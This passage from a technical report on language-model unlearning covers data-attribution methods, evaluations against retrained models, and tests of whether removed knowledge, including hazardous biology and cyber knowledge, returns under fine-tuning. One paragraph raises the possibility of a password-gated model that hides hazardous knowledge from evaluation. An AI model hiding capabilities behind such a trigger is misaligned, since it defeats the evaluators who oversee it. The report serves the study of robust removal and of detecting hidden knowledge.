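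Methods that do make such predictions still differ in which missing model they estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) advises researchers to separate a method's target from the approximation it uses. That is good advice for removal claims too, because even a very accurate estimate of the wrong model doesn't support them.

### Influence functions and local adjustments

Influence functions come from statistics. Instead of removing an example, they reduce its importance in training by a tiny amount, work out how the best weights would shift in response, and extrapolate to full removal. The estimate for the loss (the model's error) on a test question is

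change in test loss ≈ (1/N) · g_testᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_z

N is the number of training examples, and g_test and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the test question and on the removed example z. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying g_z by the inverse of H gives the direction and distance the weights would move without z. A positive result means the model would do worse on the question if it had never trained on z.

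For example, suppose a model has one weight, its guess at a typical number, and training minimises half the squared error on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 6 shifts the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The true shift is N/(N − 1) times the estimate, which is 1.5 times here but 1.000001 times with a million numbers.

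The estimate works well in this case because there is only one best weight. A neural network can reach many different solutions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examines what the formula estimates for such networks. The researchers trained a network, then retrained it 20 times from the same starting weights, leaving out a different random example each time. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were almost useless for predicting the results of retraining.

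Bae and colleagues found three main reasons for the mismatch:

- The formula describes what happens near the trained weights, while retraining from scratch can end at a different solution.
- To make H invertible, researchers add a damping term, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Some of the change after retraining then comes from further training on the other data, and would happen whichever example was missing.

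The errors from extrapolating in a straight line and from approximating H⁻¹ were much smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained model and raises the loss on the removed example, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data or moving its weights far. For the same five classifiers, the influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually assume.

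They point out that this is fine for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is more of a problem for removal claims. The PBRF is a local adjustment that makes the model worse on one example and keeps everything else about the same, which is roughly what a common unlearning procedure does. If an unlearned model agrees with an influence estimate, that may only show that two local adjustments of the original model agree.

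The same caution applies to large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also treats the PBRF as the target, and researchers have used the method on models with 52 billion weights. A high score for a document is evidence that the document is relevant to the model's output, but it doesn't estimate how the model would answer if its developer had pretrained it without that document.

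### Training as a random draw

Retrained models vary with the random seed, so there is no single retrained output to predict. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the influence of an example as the difference between two distributions of outputs, one over training runs with the example and one over runs without it. This difference can be a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

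These measures can pick out different examples. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal changed the average prediction most. Removing another point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Suppose every model trained with a document scores about 60% on a test, while half of the models trained without it score 40% and the other half score 80%. The document's average effect is zero, but a developer who reported only that would miss the large increase in variation between runs when the document is removed.

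Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against their poor results in leave-one-out tests. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so a comparison between two runs mostly reflects randomness in training. They prove that an influence function can approximate the effect of removal even when training has many possible solutions, if training runs long enough and settles at a local minimum, among other conditions. For a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, influence estimates late in training had a correlation of about 90% with estimates that followed the whole training run.

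This partly answers Bae and colleagues. Noise probably explains some of the low correlations they found, since they deleted only one example in each comparison. But unfinished training was the largest source of the mismatch in their small language model, and developers usually stop training language models before the loss stops falling.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the randomness by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. It estimates how this specific model would have turned out if the same run had lacked some of its data. To do this, it differentiates back through the entire run to calculate how the final output depends on the importance of each training example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random 1% subsets of the data and retraining. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small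 image classifier, where existing methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

This target suits someone who wants to know whether a document contributed to an output of the model they have. For the distributional definition of unlearning, it supplies only one of the many document-removed models. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over seeds to estimate the others, but this multiplies an already large amount of computation, because each prediction needs its own pass back through training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation for large sets of test questions. One pass can measure a weighted combination of questions, so they run fewer passes than there are questions and estimate the effects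 on individual questions from the results.

### Averages over many training sets

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts an output from a list of the examples in the training set. To fit one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on a chosen test example, and use regression to find the coefficients in

predicted output = β₀ + sum of βᵢ over all examples i in the training set

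*Datamodels* (2022) tested such formulas on new random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each subset, the researchers trained 100 models and averaged their outputs. The formulas' predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. A datamodel therefore estimates the average retrained model, whereas MAGIC estimates a single run. Each coefficient is also an average over random choices of the other training examples.

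Counterfactual memorisation uses the same kind of experiment to measure how much a model's performance on a text depends on having trained on that text:

memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) trained 400 language models for each of three datasets. Each model had about 112 million weights and was trained on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

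A report about a suspended school student scored 0.28, while two automatically generated notices about stock options scored about 0.04. The notices followed a template with many near-copies in the data, so models could predict them well without having trained on those particular notices. Among roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). A low score can therefore belong to a text that the model predicts very well, like the boilerplate that Liu and colleagues' retrained models completed even after it was deleted from the training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition.

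Zhang and colleagues use the same difference to measure a document's effect on other texts, which they call counterfactual influence. In both cases, the reference is an average over models trained on a quarter of the data. A document-removed model trains on far more of the data, so it has many more chances to learn the same content from other documents.

### One fact in three documents

Suppose three documents state the same fact and nothing else in the training data supports it. A model answers a question about the fact correctly with probability 0.90 if at least one of the documents is in its training data, and with probability 0.25 if none is. These figures are invented and leave out variation between training runs.

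If any one document is left out, the probability stays at 0.90 because the other two remain, so each leave-one-out effect is 0. Leaving out all three lowers the probability to 0.25, so the joint effect is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint gain, divides this 0.65 among the three documents. Each document's share is its average contribution when the documents are added one at a time, in every possible order. The first document added raises the probability by 0.65, and the other two add nothing. Each document comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is 0.65 × 2/6, or about 0.217.

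The average effect over random training sets is different again. A document makes a difference only if both of the others are missing. If each training set is a random quarter of the data, both are missing with probability 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, and the average effect is 0.56 × 0.65 ≈ 0.37. With random halves, the average effect is 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 0.16, which is the coefficient an ordinary linear datamodel would assign to each document.

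| Quantity | Each document | Sum over the three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of adding the document to data without the other two | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| Average effect, training on random quarters | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| Average effect, training on random halves | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Shapley value | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| Actual effect of removing all three | n/a | 0.65 |

The sums explain two findings that seem to conflict. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that adding up influence estimates tended to underestimate the effect of removing a group. It notes that removing one point from a cluster may barely change a model, even if removing the whole cluster would change it much more. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that near-duplicates make added-up scores too high, because each duplicate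 looks valuable when considered alone. In the example, the sum is too low when influences are measured from the full dataset and too high when they are measured from data without any of the documents. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) expresses the average effect of deleting a group as the sum of the individual influences plus a residual, which can be large when documents repeat each other.

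The Shapley values add up to the right total and are a reasonable way to divide payment among three authors. But no retraining run produces a drop of 0.217, so the values do not predict what the model would do if one author withdrew.

Finding that no single document mattered therefore doesn't show that the model would know the fact without all of them. In the example, each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but the model wouldn't know the fact without the three together. Suppose the three authors request deletion in turn, and the developer checks each document separately against the original training data. It will find no effect each time and leave the model unchanged. After the third request, the model will still answer correctly 90% of the time, while the document-removed model would do so 25% of the time. The developer has to estimate the combined effect of all the deletions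 requested so far.

### Using predictions as unlearning targets

A developer can also use attribution to perform the unlearning. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) starts from the "missing targets" problem. Many unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set, but the developer doesn't know how high it should go. The right level for each example is its loss under a document-removed model. The loss on a deleted photograph should hardly change if the retain set contains many similar ones, and the loss on some retained photographs should rise if they resemble the deleted ones.

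Without these targets, a method stops too early for some examples and too late for others. Georgiev and colleagues show this for SCRUB, an established method of this kind. During unlearning, the model's behaviour on different photographs came closest to that of retrained models at different times, and on many photographs it then overshot, so no single stopping point could be right for all of them.

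They first tested whether knowing the targets would solve the problem. They retrained models without the forget set, recorded the outputs, and fine-tuned the original model to match them on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This worked well, even on photographs outside the fine-tuning data, and took less than 5% of the computing needed for full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. But the method was not yet usable, because it required retraining first.

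Their practical method, datamodel matching, replaces the recorded outputs with predicted ones. For each photograph x,

target output for x = original model's output for x − sum of βᵢ(x) over the examples i in the forget set

The output here is a score for how strongly the model favours a class. Suppose the original model scores 4.0 on a deleted photograph of a rare boat, and the coefficients of the forget set add up to 2.5. The target is then 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. For a deleted photograph of an ordinary cat with the same original score, the coefficients might add up to only 0.1, which gives a target of 3.9. Fine-tuning then moves both outputs towards their targets. If an output overshoots its target, later steps bring it back, which ordinary gradient ascent does not do.

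Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a 17-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. They compared the outputs of 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, photograph by photograph. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining without noticeably reducing accuracy. It clearly beat the earlier methods that adjust a trained model, which often produced models further from the retrained ones than the original model was. The largest remaining differences were on some retained photographs, possibly because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to them.

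These comparisons leave out the computing needed to fit the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time step shared among many requests. Their regressions used between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models, so a developer with one request would do better to retrain. Georgiev and colleagues also tried TRAK, an approximation related to influence functions that needed about a thousandth of the computing. It gave worse results than full datamodels but better results than earlier methods.

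The linear formula also works poorly when documents repeat each other. In the three-document example, a datamodel fitted on random halves would subtract 0.49 from 0.90 and set a target of 0.41, when the true value is 0.25. The method predicts class scores, not probabilities, but the same problem arises because a sum of separate effects can't represent the fact that any one document is enough. The unlearned model would match its target but retain some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Testing it against the same predictions wouldn't reveal the error, so checking the result requires at least some real retraining.

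Georgiev and colleagues limit their results to classification with few classes. A language model chooses among many thousands of possible tokens at every step, and they expect a direct extension of the method to require a lot of computation. They also tested only outputs, so it remains unknown how much of the deleted data's effect persists in the weights.

### Checks against real retraining

Researchers can now compute attribution scores for models far larger than those they can feasibly retrain many times. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran their method on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They used GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights, for comparisons with retrained models. On the largest model they used a test that requires less compute, measuring how a little extra training on the top-ranked examples changes the model's predictions.

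In September 2026, Chen and colleagues ran their tests on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights trained on simple stories. That month, *dattri-LLM* (2026) described tests on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 language models that replayed training 50 times, each time without one block of text, and measured the change in loss on 64 other blocks. Ilyas and Engstrom's check on Gemma-2B is among the largest, but it covered only fine-tuning data.

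The newest results concern facts that appear in many documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that stated a fact above the others. When one document stated each fact, TRAK, one of these methods, found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. A simple keyword search did well however many documents stated the fact.

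This is partly what a good leave-one-out estimate should do, since no single document matters much when 49 others state the same fact. But Yu and colleagues also found a defect, which is that the usual gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model is 99% sure of the word that states the fact, that word contributes only 1% of what it otherwise would, and the rest of the document outweighs it. Removing this factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document made several methods almost perfect on this task.

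They tested the change on a separate fact-tracing benchmark by removing the documents each method ranked highest, retraining with eight seeds, and measuring the drop in factual accuracy. A larger drop means the method found documents the model depended on more. With the largest number of documents removed, the drop was 8% for TRAK with the 1 − p factor and 40% without it. This is good evidence that the corrected scores find influential documents, but it does not show that they can predict the size of the drop, which a developer would need to do without a retrained model.

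Many of the accuracy figures also come from removing random examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* explains that this is an easy case because a random subset resembles the rest of the data, so the model changes little without it. Forget sets are usually coherent groups, such as one author's books or all the papers on a virus. Researchers could run a harder test with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models by using the unfiltered model and its data to predict the filtered model's score on hazardous biology, then comparing the prediction with the real score.

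## Testing whether removed knowledge returns under fine-tuning

Attribution methods and most unlearning benchmarks compare what models output. Models with the same outputs may not have the same knowledge, because a model's answers depend both on what its weights contain and on whether the model uses it. In the invented five-model table, the unlearned and topic-removed models had almost the same score before fine-tuning but different scores after it. A relearning test tries to distinguish such models by fine-tuning both on related data and measuring how fast, or how fully, the knowledge appears.

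### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, set up the most favourable case for judging a model by its outputs. They trained a language model with 100 million weights (their "reference model") on two billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean, and a topic-removed model of the same design (their "oracle") on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the topic-removed one on both English and Korean text, until the two gave almost the same next-token probabilities. Real unlearning methods have to aim for this result without a topic-removed model to copy.

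Next, they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and judged each model by the one that taught it Korean fastest. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the topic-removed model. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the original model had learned all four arithmetic operations and the topic-removed model had learned only addition and subtraction.

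To check whether copying itself makes a model quick to relearn, the researchers trained a model with random initial weights to match the same outputs. It learned the removed skill at about the same rate as the topic-removed model. All three models had behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so the fast relearning must come from the weights the original model started with.

These models are small, and Korean made up half of the first model's training data. The experiment also doesn't identify what survived, which could be anything from Korean grammar to a general ability to process Korean letters. But it is strong evidence that matching outputs isn't enough to show that knowledge was removed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and recommends also comparing an unlearned model's internal representations with those of a retrained model.

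### Copying the behaviour into new weights

The control suggests a way to remove knowledge. A developer could first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a second model, starting from random weights, to copy the first model's outputs. The second model would learn to behave as if the knowledge were gone, without inheriting the first model's weights. Developers already use this kind of training, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models.

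Lee and colleagues tried this with GradDiff, RMU and a third method, MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on unwanted text. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the topic-removed model. Distillation helped less when the initial unlearning was less effective. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt, and distillation helped the RMU model less.

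Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training from scratch. A cheaper version, UNDO, only partly destroys the unlearned weights before repairing them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random weights

At α = 0 the weights don't change, and at α = β = 1 they are completely random. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then continues until the model regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the skills the developer wants to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

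Damaging the models more made them more resistant, but repairing them then took more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the topic-removed model with 60–80% of the computing needed for retraining. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires judging every document. The saving in labelling may matter more to a large developer, since 60–80% of a pretraining run is still very expensive.

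The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They also had no Gemma model trained without the hazardous material, so they could not measure how close UNDO came to matching such a model's resistance to relearning.

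### How fast is too fast?

Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. If an unlearned model regains its old accuracy after 100 steps of fine-tuning, that alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden, because a model without the knowledge might also need only 100 steps to learn it.

Comparison with a topic-removed model addresses much of this objection. If that model needs 2,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, then 100 steps is fast. In privacy research, where the forget set is a list of documents, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) describes comparing relearning times with those of a retrained model as an existing approach. The comparison can still go wrong in several ways.

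Some relearning tests teach a model so much that it appears to have retained knowledge it never had. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers retrained without one class of images. These classifiers scored 0% on the missing class before relearning and between 39% and 86% after an earlier relearning test, depending on the class. In the 86% case, the original model had scored 92%. Without the retrained model for comparison, a score that high could be mistaken for evidence that the knowledge had never been removed. The paper's own test produced lower scores, between 4% and 54%, but these were still above zero.

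The result also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that, for all three unlearning methods tested, texts with the same sentence structure as the forget set restored more of it than texts on the same topic. An unlearned model might therefore appear to relearn much faster than the topic-removed model on one dataset and only slightly faster on another.

Psychologists have used relearning speed as a sign of memory since Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested for the same effect in speech-recognition models that learned one language and then switched to another. The models relearned their first language 14% faster than other models learned it for the first time. Knowing any similar language might explain some of that advantage,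 so the researchers also compared, for example, a model that had switched from German to French with one that had switched from English to French. The model that had once learned German still had an advantage when both were trained on German. A developer testing for hidden virology knowledge could similarly use a baseline model trained on plenty of related biology.

A newer result suggests that the baseline must also match the unlearned model in general ability. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict moves in chess games but left every move made in reply to check out of the training signal, though the models still read those moves as part of the game. When the researchers put the moves back into the training signal, the most advanced models needed at most 0.78% of the tokens that an untrained model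 of the same size needs to reach the same level. The figure was at most 7.5% when it included the steps that prepared the models for this training. The better a model had become at the rest of chess, the less data it needed.

A model can learn a skill very quickly without having trained on it before. If a developer's topic-removed model is smaller or less capable than its unlearned model, the topic-removed model will probably learn the topic more slowly for that reason alone, and the unlearned model will look as if it had kept the topic. Conversely, an unlearning method that damages the model in general may slow its relearning and make the removal look more complete than it is.

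Marosi and Antal also tested whether the chess models were quick to learn any rule. They trained the models on a false rule, made by shuffling the labels of the correct moves according to a fixed scheme. An untrained model needed about the same number of tokens for the true and the false rule, while the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the false one. Something in the chess models' weights therefore favoured the true rule. In chess, this preference can come from the rest of the game, where a model learns how the pieces move. A model would have nothing comparable to help it work out an arbitrary date, so a preference for the true date would be evidence that it had already learned that date.

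### When the weights do not depend on the answer

The answer-swap counterfactual, which Deeb and Roger propose as a definition of removal, is based on this property of arbitrary facts. An unlearning procedure U has removed the information about a question if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, treated as random. If the question is what year the World Health Organization was founded, Y could be 1948 in half of all possible worlds and 1949 in the other half. The trained weights θ depend on Y because the training data state the answer. U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

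With two equally likely answers, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. If no examination of the unlearned weights can predict Y better than a coin toss, the uncertainty remains one bit and the mutual information is zero. If the best possible examination gives the right answer 90% of the time, the weights still contain at least 0.53 bits about Y.

Zero mutual information is a much stricter requirement than a low test score. Suppose a developer trains a model to say 1949 when the truth is 1948, and 1948 when the truth is 1949. The model scores 0% on the question but still contains the whole bit of information, because anyone who knows about the swap can recover the truth.

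The definition is also stricter than a comparison with the document-removed model, which can learn the date from any document that remains. A topic-removed model meets the definition if the filter caught every text that states or implies the date. However, the definition covers only questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess, so it doesn't apply to skills or to facts that a model could work out from general knowledge.

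### Training on some facts and testing others

Nobody can retrain a large model in a world where the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 instead of 1948, so Deeb and Roger use a fine-tuning test to estimate how much information remains in the model after removal.

1. Choose independent facts that the original model knows, and divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
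3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.
5. Check that the same fine-tuning teaches nothing about V to a model that has learned neither set.

If the method only trained the model to withhold answers, fine-tuning on T should undo this for V as well. If the method removed the facts, fine-tuning on T cannot restore those in V, because T contains no information about V.

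In the main experiments, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The researchers used the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tested GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mostly with a Llama model of 8 billion weights. Unlearning used plain text while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by spoiling one format. They summarised the result as

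recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning / original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning

The 2024 result of at least 88% for facts from pretraining is this rate, measured at settings that reduced accuracy on other tasks by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the researchers applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on other tasks fell to 25%, accuracy on V after fine-tuning still stayed high.

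Even a model that never had the removed knowledge would have a recovery rate above zero, because guessing gets some answers right. In the invented table at the start of this report, the unlearned model scored 66% after fine-tuning and the original scored 72%, a recovery rate of 92%. The topic-removed model scored 42%, so its recovery rate would be 58%, even though it had no knowledge to recover. Measured from that baseline, the unlearned model regained (66 − 42) / (72 − 42), or 80%, of the gap between the topic-removed model and the original. This correction would also lower Deeb and Roger's figures, though probably not enough to change their conclusion.

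The fifth step is the hardest to carry out. Deeb and Roger ran this check for a fourth dataset, which consists of invented names with random years of birth. They took a model that had never seen this data and fine-tuned it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They could not run the same check on facts from pretraining, because the original model already knew them. The check would require a topic-removed model, which is the same baseline that is missing elsewhere. Instead, they relied on choosing facts that looked independent.

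Fine-tuning a model on some facts may improve its answers about others, even when the facts look independent. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, made a multiple-choice version of the TOFU questions about invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on some of them. The model's accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although facts about one invented author should reveal nothing about another. The questions presumably share patterns that help a model guess.

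Whether removed knowledge appears to return can also depend on the scoring method. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. When they scored the letter (A to D) that the model rated most likely, the models tended to regain the original model's accuracy. When they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, accuracy didn't recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. Choosing the right letter still requires some knowledge, but developers should state the scoring method when they report how much knowledge returned.

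Feng and colleagues conclude that such tests can overstate or understate unlearning, and they want evaluators to report how much information a test adds to the model. Excess description length is one attempt to measure this. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't account for all the evidence. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on only five examples from outside the forget set raised its accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Five unrelated examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

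High accuracy on V is therefore good evidence that the weights contain the facts, if T teaches nothing about V, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that the facts are absent. To check whether the test can detect well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly contained them. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, while training it to keep answering questions about other people. Accuracy on the targeted birth years fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on T quickly raised it to 83%.

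The test might still miss facts that a method has hidden separately in different parts of the model, because fine-tuning on T would then not help the model recall V. Roger raises a more worrying possibility in the discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*. If developers ever learned to make models resist fine-tuning, a model could give hazardous answers only to people who know a password, and the test would not detect the hidden knowledge. He thinks such resistance is unlikely against someone who has the weights and decent resources.

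### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The invented birth years gave a different result from the other datasets, but only after an error was corrected. In the first version of the experiment, fine-tuning brought the facts back, as it did for the other datasets. A reviewer's question then led Deeb and Roger to discover that the dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays, so they corrected it and repeated the experiment. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that knew none of the birth years would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly everything the test can detect.

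The model had learned the random birth years in a short fine-tuning stage, unlike the other facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. One commenter on Roger's post suggests that the model stores the birth years separately, so nothing connects T and V. Someone replied that the exact years of historical events are also quite separate facts, yet they came back about as well as the rest. On this limited evidence, the superficial-change explanation seems more likely to me, but spreading invented facts through a pretraining dataset would be a better test.

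This matters for benchmarks such as TOFU and DUSK, which rely on fine-tuned facts. They have the best reference models, but they may test the kind of knowledge that is easiest to remove. The evidence comes from a single dataset, so the size of the problem is unclear. Until researchers know more, a developer who wants to remove something learned in pretraining should not rely on a method's success at removing fine-tuned facts.

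### Newer methods on the same test

Some methods now resist fine-tuning much better than those of 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why fine-tuning reverses unlearning so easily. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions, which many different inputs share, and only slightly in the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the activations in the shared directions, and that fine-tuning on T often reverses more than 90% of that change. Their method, MCU, leaves the shared directions out of the unlearning objective, so that training acts mainly on the others.

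They ran Deeb and Roger's test on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table compares plain RMU with their most resistant combination overall, which adds MCU to two other recent techniques. The figures are percentage accuracy, and guessing would give about 25.

| Facts to remove | Original model | RMU | RMU after fine-tuning on T | MCU combination | MCU combination after fine-tuning on T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
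| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Most of the lost accuracy came back with RMU, but with the MCU combination it stayed close to guessing, and the model's MMLU score fell by no more than 1.3 points. The 88% figure therefore no longer describes what unlearning can do.

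It's less clear that the facts are gone. MCU changes directions that are more specific to individual inputs, so it could be hiding facts one by one, which Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss. A developer could check for this by adapting Marosi and Antal's control, training one copy of the unlearned model on the true answers to V and another on false ones. If the weights contain no information about V, both copies should learn equally fast on average. A clear difference in either direction would show that some information remains.

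In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of the distillation work, Lee suspects that no efficient method will robustly remove a capability from a finished model, because the same weights support many abilities. The MCU results are some evidence against this, but they concern separate facts, such as dates, while Lee's experiments concerned a language and a branch of arithmetic. A method that removes facts could still fail to remove skills.

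### Slower than a model that never learned

With a topic-removed baseline, slow relearning does not prove removal, as *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) shows. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, as Rathi and Radford had done, but they also trained the model against some of that text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the filtered documents.

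The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The RMU models in the table are filtered models to which they applied RMU after pretraining.

| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 times |
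| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 times |

The filtered model serves as the topic-removed model here. At the largest size, the DETER model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the filtered model. Missing knowledge can't explain this difference, because the filtered model was trained without the topic, so something in the DETER model's weights makes medical text harder to learn.

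Such a model may even contain information that the filtered model lacks. Gradient ascent on a sentence that gives a date makes that date less likely. If the sentence had given another date, training would have made that one less likely instead, so the final weights could depend on which date was true. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test this, but it means a DETER model could fail the answer-swap definition while relearning more slowly than a model that meets it. A claim that the removed documents had no influence on the DETER model would also be false, since the developer used them in training.

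In a comparison of two versions of the method, the models' outputs revealed little about how much fine-tuning they needed to relearn the removed knowledge. The versions differed in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running averages, which guide the size and direction of each step. In models with 113 million weights, one version raised the loss on medical papers by 0.47 and the other by 10.99. The second model appeared to know far less about medicine and had also become much worse at biology. Yet both needed about the same amount of fine-tuning to relearn, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as with filtering alone.

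Slow relearning makes misuse harder whatever its cause, but the protection is small in absolute terms. Every model reached the unfiltered model's performance, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest one had processed in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and pretrained each model with a single seed, so they don't claim that the trend will continue in larger models or other subjects.

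### Telling removal from collapse

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has ruined it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to detect this from changes inside the model. They use three sets of text: the material to be removed, related material that the model should keep, and general text. For each weight, they calculate how strongly the model's error on a set of texts responds to that weight, by averaging the squared gradient over the texts. If F is the list of these values, the effect of unlearning on a set of texts is

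shift = ‖F before − F after‖ / ‖F before‖ × 100%

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A large shift on the unwanted material and a small one on general text suggests a targeted change. A large shift on general text suggests widespread damage.

They applied this to versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, produced by different methods intended to remove hazardous knowledge. They gave 11 of these versions the same limited fine-tuning, and the models fell into three groups.

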